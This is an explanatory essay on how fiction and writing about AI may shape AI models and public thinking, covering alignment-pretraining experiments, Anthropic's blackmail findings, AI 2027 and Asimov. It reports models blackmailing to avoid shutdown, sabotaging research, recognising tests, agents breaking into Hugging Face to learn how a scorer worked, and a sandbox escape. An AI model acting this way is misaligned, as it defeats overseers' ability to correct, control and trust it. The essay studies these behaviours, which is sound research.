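| Laws predict films, recalculated | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The study probably reversed the labels. It seems to have done the same with its finding that research papers predict films, since those numbers match a test of whether films predict papers. Films predicting papers would fit the idea of a Pygmalion effect better than the published finding does.

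Neither reversed result is reliable, however, because the test covers only eight years, 2017 to 2024. The equation predicts each year from the two before it, which leaves six years to predict. It has five numbers to estimate from those six years, so it can fit almost any data. The study's version of the test also assumes a large sample. A version designed for small samples raises the figure for laws predicting films from 0.02% to 51% and puts the figure for films predicting papers at 28%.

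The counts are also small. The study lists one law in 2017 and five in 2024, while the number of AI films fell from 28 in 2019 to 15 in 2024. It also gives every film the same weight, so its counts would not show whether the president had watched *WarGames* in a given year.

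## Whether AI models learn to misbehave from stories

Fiction can also influence AI directly. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, including novels, film scripts and decades of argument about both. Some researchers think models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, stories about dangerous machines could make the models more dangerous.

### How a model could learn the part

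A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Prediction is easier if the model identifies what kind of character is speaking, so it learns to continue the lines of pirates, doctors and talking computers. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to make it answer as one character, a helpful assistant.

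Post-training can't cover every situation. Where it gives no guidance, the model may fall back on what it learned about AI behavior from its pretraining text, some of which is about HAL and Skynet. People's expectation that AI will turn on them would then help cause it to happen. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend.

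In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. His worry covers research papers and online essays as well as novels. He told the news site Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

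Some early evidence pointed to a film. Researchers used a statistical method to estimate which training texts contributed most to a model's answers. For an answer about an AI preferring to keep functioning, the top result was a script involving HAL. But a model can also learn about self-preservation from human characters. Bronson Schoen, commenting on TurnTrout's post, pointed out that the second result was a passage about an exhausted man facing a snake.

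Anthropic found a clearer case while training Claude 4. The publication Transformer reports that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. A model can evidently learn a persona from text about AI, but these transcripts were about an earlier Claude model, which resembles Claude 4 much more closely than HAL does.

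### Training models on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in January 2026. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is very small by current standards, but it allowed them to train several models from scratch and vary only the text about AI:

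- One model learned from ordinary web text.
- Another learned from web text after a filter had removed discussion of AI, along with material about sinister non-human minds such as HAL. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.
- A third learned from ordinary text plus documents about AIs that misbehave when the stakes are high. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that behave well.

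Other language models wrote the added documents, in the form of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

The four models then answered thousands of questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team held back the other third to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results for the covered questions after all four models had received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

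| Training text | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the held-back questions. Adding examples of bad behaviour made the model slightly worse on the covered questions and no worse on the held-back ones.

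The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is not far from the 50% expected from random choice. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Because the team asked every question in both orders, that tendency pulls the average towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore have little to do with what the model had learned about AI.

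After post-training, the order oddly reversed, and the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later. Timing seems to matter, because the reversal disappeared when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining. Those models chose the misaligned action between two thirds and three quarters of the time before post-training, and still did so 42% or 43% of the time afterwards.

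The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed discussion of AI in general, so the improvement could have come from removing robot stories, alarming essays, technical papers, or all of them. The added documents also mixed invented scenes with articles.

Tice and colleagues tested stories separately, but only friendly ones. One set was public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The other was nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an invented symbol for a name. Both sets did much worse than the main documents, and the researchers call the results negative. They suggest that most of a story's text is plot and scenery, and that small models may be unable to apply a lesson from an everyday scene to a high-stakes decision. The main documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the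 stories did. If friendly fiction has so little effect on a model of this size, hostile fiction may have little effect too, but the study didn't test that.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown in invented workplace dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) considered three explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the model might have generalised badly from other parts of its training, or the safety training might have had gaps.

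They concluded that gaps in safety training were "largely responsible". Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but the test gave the model tools to act with. They think that in such an unfamiliar situation, Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI in the story to do. They cite science fiction only as the place where the model "most likely" learned what to expect.

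In a related test of whether models would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as a character named Claude, but had less effect on how it played other AI characters. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, however, and the result doesn't show where its ideas about those other characters came from.

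The researchers also had a model write new stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of a word) significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a separate experiment with a larger mixture of constitutional documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though this can't be credited to the stories alone. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to documents the team was already using cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

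Many of the 12,000 stories described the AI's inner life as well as its actions, showing it staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a boundary. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether describing the AI's inner life mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Their results are more encouraging for fiction than those of Tice and colleagues. This could be because Anthropic used much larger models or because its stories explained why the characters behaved well.

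Good stories could have reduced the blackmail even if bad ones didn't cause it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have had to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

Training without stories also worked. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. That matched the best result from training on imitations of the tests, which took 28 times as much text. The success of so little ordinary advice suggests that the main problem was a gap in the model's training, whatever the model was falling back on.

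A simpler explanation for the blackmail is that it was a way for the model to achieve its goal. In an example Anthropic published, the model had been given an aim to pursue and reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason, since an AI with almost any goal has grounds to keep running. We can't tell from the model's written reasoning whether it was imitating fiction, because a machine in a thriller would say much the same thing.

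Press coverage focused on the internet's role. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes (2026) told readers of the technology site Futurism that the company was blaming the internet, and asked why it couldn't take responsibility itself. Anthropic had invited this reading with a post on the social network X that traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and said that its post-training at the time had made the problem neither worse nor better. This is compatible with the paper, because a model can learn a behaviour from text and safety training can then fail to replace it. But the paper gives more weight to the company's own omissions than the post, which begins with other people's writing. "Internet text" also covers much more than science fiction.

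### OpenAI's mostly negative result

Two months before Anthropic's paper, OpenAI had tried the documents from Tice and colleagues on a more capable model. Its paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of a model similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 documents about misbehaving ones, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

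On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. The pattern mostly did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. The versions with good and bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven sets of chat tests. The good examples led to better behaviour on a blackmail test, which fits Anthropic's findings, but the bad examples did so on a test of concern for human well-being. Both versions did at least as well as the third on every chat test. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable.

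These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that models copy the machines they read about. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour a more prominent subject, so that the model learns good conduct faster in later training. The company cautions that it tried only one collection of documents, perhaps too small, and left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone. Anthropic used different documents and included safety training, so both sets of results can be right.

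### The case that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a stake in this question because critics told it that publishing such scenarios could cause the misalignment it hoped to prevent. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group pointed out that Claude behaves mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator.

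Claude 4 is a weak example for the group's argument because Anthropic later attributed the model's blackmail to expectations from pretraining. A reader commenting on the reply had already objected that a model in a situation outside its post-training may go back to playing characters it learned earlier. The argument holds up better for everyday conversations, which post-training covers extensively.

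AI Futures Project also discussed a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The model did this more often afterwards, but most later training that addressed its behaviour greatly reduced the effect. The group thinks such prophecies come true only when they are very prominent in the training data and developers do little to counter them.

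It predicts more trouble from training that rewards models for solving hard problems, which could make them so intent on success that they treat rules as obstacles. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents fits this prediction better than it fits a film plot. The agents were trying to find out how an automated scorer worked, a motive no famous fictional machine has.

### Early values and late contradictions

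Experiments from the second half of 2026 have produced conflicting results about when a model needs to encounter good examples. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The comments judged the documents' content by a written set of values. Models that received these comments from the beginning made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Models that received them only near the end did not, although they became better at resisting users' attempts to trick them into harmful answers. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 in a larger model with more training, but that model still had only 3 billion parameters.

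Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added late. Their documents described situations like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues tried to teach general values, which may take longer.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training could undo what a model had learned from documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair-sharing charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice decisions with ones that favoured profit cut that figure to 13%, though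 the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

This weakens the hope that a library of good stories could make AI safe, because a small amount of contradictory training can override what the stories teach. It should also reassure people who worry about bad stories. When Baines and colleagues reversed the experiment, a model that had learned to seek profit did so in 92% of conflicts, and the same small number of opposing examples reduced this to 46%. Neither result helps in situations that later training doesn't reach, where Anthropic located the problem.

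### Filtering, labelling and adding stories

Developers could respond by filtering out text about misaligned AI, labelling it as bad, or adding text about AIs that behave well. Turner's 2025 essay proposed filtering and giving more weight to good examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*. One advantage of labelling is that a model can learn to recognise bad examples that nobody labelled, whereas a filter has to catch nearly all of them.

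The idea of writing new stories has attracted the most enthusiasm. Transformer reports that one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) complains that people have given AI models thousands of frightening stories about AI, and calls for better ones. The evidence supports adding good examples over filtering out bad ones, but most of the successful examples were not stories in the ordinary sense. Tice and colleagues used dense documents about particular decisions, and Anthropic's most efficient material was advice.

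Filtering robot stories out of training data could also miss the texts that lead a model to misbehave. For *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, with no AI characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A version trained only on harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice about 1% of the time.

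In other experiments for *Story Imprinting*, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. If ordinary fiction has the same effect, HAL, who is courteous and competent, would be a worse influence than Skynet, but a charming human poisoner might be as bad as HAL. The stories were short, repetitive and almost without plot, and the models were trained on thousands of them together in a separate round. A single novel in a huge collection of text would have far less effect.

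Even facts that look harmless can suggest a character. In an interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in summer 2026, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on details of one person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him. A filter for villains would not have removed any of those details.

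Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gave Transformer a separate reason to filter out descriptions of the security measures that companies use on their own models. A model without this information, Westover said, would have to work out for itself how to get around the measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. This argument is about what a model knows rather than which character it plays, and it applies far more to technical papers than to novels.

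### Tests that read like fiction

A test in which an AI can use blackmail to prevent its own replacement has the plot of a thriller. If the model responds to the test as if it were a story, the result is partly evidence about how AIs behave in stories. Such tests still matter, because a model that plays the villain while connected to a real email account will send real emails.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the behaviour occurs at all. Anthropic's results changed considerably with the AI's name, which should have made no difference. A blackmail rate of 65% therefore applies to one model in one scenario, and isn't the chance that the model would blackmail someone in a real office. Testers can learn more by varying the name, the tone and the amount of drama, and checking whether the behaviour persists.

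Testers can also make the scenarios more realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) recruited 100 people with specialised knowledge of AI to rate 100 test scenarios, which scored an average of 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism. The most extreme situations seem less plausible, but they are often the ones testers most need to examine. A model may also recognise a test that people find realistic. According to Transformer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was in a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, whereas its predecessor had inferred this less than 10% of the time. Redwood Research thought the likely cause was that Sonnet 4.5 had encountered such tests in training.

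A good score can also mislead, because a model may have learned to behave well only in the kind of story the test uses. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

### Should people write less about dangerous AI?

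The experiments give novelists and essayists little reason to avoid writing about AI that misbehaves. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of examples of AI behaving badly to pretraining, roughly the length of 40,000 novels. The model behaved only slightly worse, and after post-training it behaved better than a model trained without the added examples. Documents added late in training had a larger and more lasting effect, but developers choose the training data at that stage.

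Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked Turner to make clear that people should still discuss how AI could go wrong. He wrote that the place to intervene was "in the AIs, not in the human discourse". Turner added a note to his essay, writing that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions and that their silence would make no noticeable difference among trillions of other tokens. But he also wrote that public discussion would do some harm if the effect proved strong and most developers ignored it.

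Avoiding discussion of misaligned AI would also have drawbacks. Another commenter on TurnTrout's post pointed out that if unfiltered text can produce misaligned AI, developers need to know this, and they can't find out unless people discuss misaligned AI.

The case for care is stronger with detailed records of experiments on named models than with stories. Claude 4 picked up a deceptive persona from published transcripts about an earlier Claude, and an expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought documents about a specific model were more worrying than stories about AI in general. Researchers can still publish their findings and ask developers to leave the raw transcripts out of training data.

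## Using stories deliberately to think about AI

A story can help people think about AI even when they know it isn't evidence. A claim such as "these rules will keep a robot safe" covers every situation the robot could meet, so one situation in which the rules fail is enough to refute it. That situation only has to be possible, so a novelist can invent it as well as an engineer can.

Writing a story also forces people to fill in what an argument leaves vague. To write a story in which humans stay in control of advanced AI, for example, a novelist has to decide who can switch it off and what happens when that person is asleep.

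Fiction can also make an abstract problem concrete. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people spend years raising digital creatures. Then the company that made them collapses, and the owners have to find money to move them off an ageing platform. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) ranked the novella first among stories that anticipated how real AI developed. The ranking is little evidence of Chiang's foresight, because anyone who looks back over a large number of stories will always find a few good matches. But the novella let readers in 2010 think about who pays to maintain a machine that people have grown attached to.

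### "Runaround" and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the short story "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other laws.

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where the equipment that shields them from the sun is failing. They need selenium to repair it, so Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law, which tells it to protect itself. A danger near the pool could destroy the robot, and it grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance, self-protection pushes Speedy back exactly as hard as Donovan's weak order pulls it forward.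 Speedy circles the pool at that distance, babbling as if drunk, while the men run out of time.

A simple equation, which isn't in the story, gives the same result. Suppose the order pulls the robot with strength *p*, and the danger repels it with strength *k* divided by the distance *d*. The robot stops where the two are equal, at *d* = *k*/*p*. If *k* is 100 and *p* is 5, it stops 20 metres away. Doubling *k*, the strength of the Third Law, would move it to 40 metres, and an order four times as strong would bring it to 5 metres.

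Powell finally walks out into the deadly sunlight. His danger triggers the First Law, which overrides everything else, and Speedy rescues him. Nothing in the robot has broken. Its makers had a sensible commercial reason to protect it, and Donovan had no reason to think his tone mattered, but their choices together nearly killed both men.

A careful reader could object that the Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy should have obeyed. He doesn't because Asimov treats the laws as forces of varying strength. "Runaround" therefore shows a fault in weighted laws, but not in strictly ranked ones. Strict ranking has a different fault, since a robot would follow even a careless order that led to its destruction.

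Readers had good reasons to take the laws for a design. The laws are short, numbered and ranked, and in *I, Robot* Asimov presented them as an extract from a technical handbook. He also encouraged the idea in a 1981 essay for the magazine *Compute!*, where he argued that the laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots.

They don't work as a design, partly because they leave the difficult words undefined. A robot that had to prevent all harm might confiscate cigarettes or forbid surgery. Developers also don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They can train it on written rules, but, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains, they can't check whether it has really absorbed them.

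### Thought experiments, parables and scenarios

In a thought experiment, someone fixes a few conditions and asks what follows. Bostrom, for example, imagines a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to examine whether a machine could do enormous harm without malice. The answer depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the conditions. A good thought experiment can show that something is possible, or that two beliefs conflict, but not how likely anything is.

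Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with a parable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper. One of them suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The parable clearly explains the worry that people will build powerful AI before they know how to control it. But it supports that worry only as far as AI resembles an owl, and the reader needs other evidence of that resemblance. An optimist could reply with a parable about people who domesticated wolves without a theory of how to do it.

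A scenario describes a possible future step by step. Planners often write several and check whether a policy would work in all of them. CFG's *The future of AI* does this with five scenarios, ranging from a collapse of interest in AI to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The exercise can be useful even if none of the five comes true. A scenario offered as a forecast has to meet a higher standard, because people can compare it with events.

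### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. By the end of that year AI far exceeds people at every mental task, and OpenBrain has found signs that its system is sabotaging safety research. A committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain does not slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer method, which works.

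Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the AI 2027 scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

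On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as something so detailed could be, but that choosing the most likely event at every step would have made it too dull. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, any single month will probably be uneventful, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, and Lifland thought they had probably included too few.

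The story is much more specific than its writers' beliefs. It gives the AI a particular set of goals that Lifland thought was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. He also thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, although that outcome is what most people remember about the scenario.

The team wanted to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. In the ending they published, a pause of a few months happens to be enough. This doesn't prove that no safer route exists, but writing the ending showed the team that they didn't have one to propose.

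### The forecasts behind the story

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would do all of an AI company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. One of their methods starts with the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 this length was 15 minutes, and they thought it was doubling every 4.5 months.

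Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was that AI would need to manage tasks that take about six weeks, or 250 working hours. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings. At a steady pace, these would take 45 months, until December 2028. But the forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, all ten would take 29 months, until August 2027.

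In the accelerating version, the doubling times (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on) never add up to more than 45 months, however many doublings there are. Tasks would therefore reach unlimited length by December 2028, when steady growth would have brought them to six weeks. The early dates depended heavily on this assumption of acceleration, which had little data behind it. Critics found other problems with the forecast, and in May 2025 Lifland moved this method's median (the date with a 50% chance) from 2027 to 2029.

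In the story, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027. After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic gave 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the team used this forecast mainly to explain its reasoning, not to determine the plot.

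### How the dates moved

The next table shows the writers' medians for a later milestone, AI that is at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work. The medians come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
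| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

When the scenario came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later because the milestone could also take decades. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median and so exaggerated the delay. The title made that mistake easier, and Lifland has accepted that it drew attention to the exact year.

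The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected AI to outperform the best teams of human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They relied mostly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

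Unlike a film, a forecast can be revised, and forecasters should revise theirs when the evidence changes. But a model that missed the speed-up so badly gives little reason to be confident in the new dates.

### *AI 2027* and events so far

The AI Futures Project has compared its AI 2027 scenario with events several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

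| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China starts to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August |
| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast | About April 2027 | About November 2026 |

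The writers were grading their own work, and they chose which measures to combine. An outside assessment had similar results. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* found the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity, spending, coding and hacking, but weaker on the effects on society. It also quotes Gary Marcus, who called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". That description fits OpenBrain, the scenario's invented company, but the scenario also gives revenue figures that readers can check, which is unusual in fiction.

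The scenario's plot is harder to score than its numerical predictions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists what it calls an unnerving number of parallels with real events. In the scenario, the authorities sideline individual workers who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon designated the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's limits on how its AI could be used, and a judge blocked the designation. A reader looking for a match will find one here, but would not have predicted the dispute from the scenario alone. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right.

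So far the scenario's most accurate predictions have been about what AI can do and how quickly it improves. That is a good reason to take its early chapters seriously, but the prediction that AI will turn against people needs separate evidence.

### Sable, Klurl and Dr Pulaski

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI made by a company called Galvanic. Sable finds a way to protect its aims from further training, copies itself out of the company, and gathers money and human helpers. It then releases a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment.

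Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of their story about Sable, a fictional AI, are not a prediction. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where anyone can foresee who will win without knowing the moves. The story works as a reply to people who can't see how software without hands could hurt anyone, because one workable route is enough to show that it is possible. The chess comparison is weaker, because we know from countless games that chess programs beat people, and there is no such record for superintelligent AI. The book's case has to rest on its arguments about how training shapes an AI's aims, which a reader can judge without the story.

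Yudkowsky, who criticised others for generalising from fictional evidence, has faced the same complaint. In his 2025 story *On Fleshling Safety*, two machines named Klurl and Trapaucius argue about whether creatures made of flesh could be dangerous. When they reach the creatures' planet, it closely matches the examples that cautious Klurl had been giving. One reader objected that this makes Klurl look like a good forecaster, even though Yudkowsky already knew what the planet would be like.

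A defender replied that Klurl repeatedly denies being able to make such precise predictions, and proposed judging a story's fairness by whether its outcome is what usually happens. By this test, a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, because most people who pray don't win, while a story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair. The test is sensible, but it can't settle an argument about AI, because people disagree about what would usually happen if someone built a superintelligent machine.

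A writer can also make a character seem right or wrong by choosing the facts of the story. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Dr Pulaski doubts that the android Data is a person, and she comes across as a bully because viewers have already grown fond of him. ADH (2026), in *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, remembers feeling indignant on Data's behalf but, now that people have real machines to compare with him, thinks she has a point.

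### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

People may come to think a scenario is more likely even when they treat it as an exercise. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Explaining an event has a similar effect. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues had people read a patient's case history and explain how it might have led to a later event, such as suicide. Those people then judged the event more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

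The effect can reverse when something is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Imagining familiar symptoms such as headaches made catching it seem more likely, but trying to imagine vague ones such as an inflamed liver made it seem less likely. A gradual loss of human influence may likewise seem less likely than a robot war because it is harder to picture. These experiments are old, and later researchers have had trouble repeating related results about how easily things come to mind.

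Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which was one reason for writing *AI 2027*. The experiments suggest this feeling needs some correction. One simple way to correct it is to explain another plausible outcome as well. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that this made people less biased towards the outcome they had explained first, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first.

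### Supplying the missing stories

Students in Budapest could describe bad AI futures much more fully than good ones, and several organisations are trying to fill that gap. The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest asked teams to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AI with broad human abilities had existed for at least five years. Scientific American describes some of the entries, including a world in which a central AI distributes goods fairly and another of digital nations without borders. Such entries can help people discover what they want and whether they would like to live in the worlds described. Some readers, for example, would find an AI in charge of all goods alarming. Because the rules excluded major wars and other catastrophes, the entries can't show that such a future is achievable.

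The institute also supported a contest for hopeful television scripts about AI that serves everyone fairly. The winner of the first round still included a murder, set in a town where AI had met all residents' needs equally until then.

Other researchers look for more useful stories, not just happier ones. For *What Can Science Fiction Tell Us About the Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy?* (2021), Hudson, Finn and Wylie interviewed technologists and writers and analysed nearly 100 recent works of science fiction. They then commissioned new stories about intelligence and justice and published them with responses from experts. The pairing is a good idea because the experts can point out which parts the writers made up. The researchers found that people struggle to say where a machine's agency begins and ends, which makes such systems difficult to govern. But they didn't test whether the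 stories led anyone to write better policy.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of. The group had insisted that *AI 2027* was only a prediction, but *Plan A* is a recommendation. The test for each step is therefore whether people could make it happen, not whether it is likely.

### How to read *Ex Machina*

A viewer can get something useful from a film without treating it as evidence. In *Ex Machina*, a programmer named Caleb spends a week interviewing Ava, a robot that his employer, Nathan, has built in a remote house. The following steps separate what the film suggests about AI from what it includes because it is a thriller.

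1. Strip the plot to its bare claim. Without the house, the robot and the romance, the claim is that an AI could manipulate the people testing it in order to escape.

2. List the assumptions. Ava knows that it is being tested, wants to leave, can work out what will move Caleb and has no concern for him afterwards. One man built it alone and gave it the body of a young woman. Caleb can unlock the doors, and nobody outside is watching.

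3. Ask which assumptions serve the drama. The lone inventor keeps the cast small, the body provides a love story, and the lack of outside supervision lets the escape succeed. The bare claim needs none of these, since an AI could manipulate a team of testers through text.

4. Look for evidence on the rest. Some models have recognised that they were in a test. FutureSearch describes how researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it succeeded and emailed one of them. That shows ability but not a wish to leave, because the researchers had asked for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such instruction, but they wanted information about their scores, not freedom. Blake Lemoine became convinced that Google's language model was sentient, so testers can be moved, though this doesn't show that the model was trying to move him.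 The evidence is therefore much better for the escape than for the motive or the manipulation.

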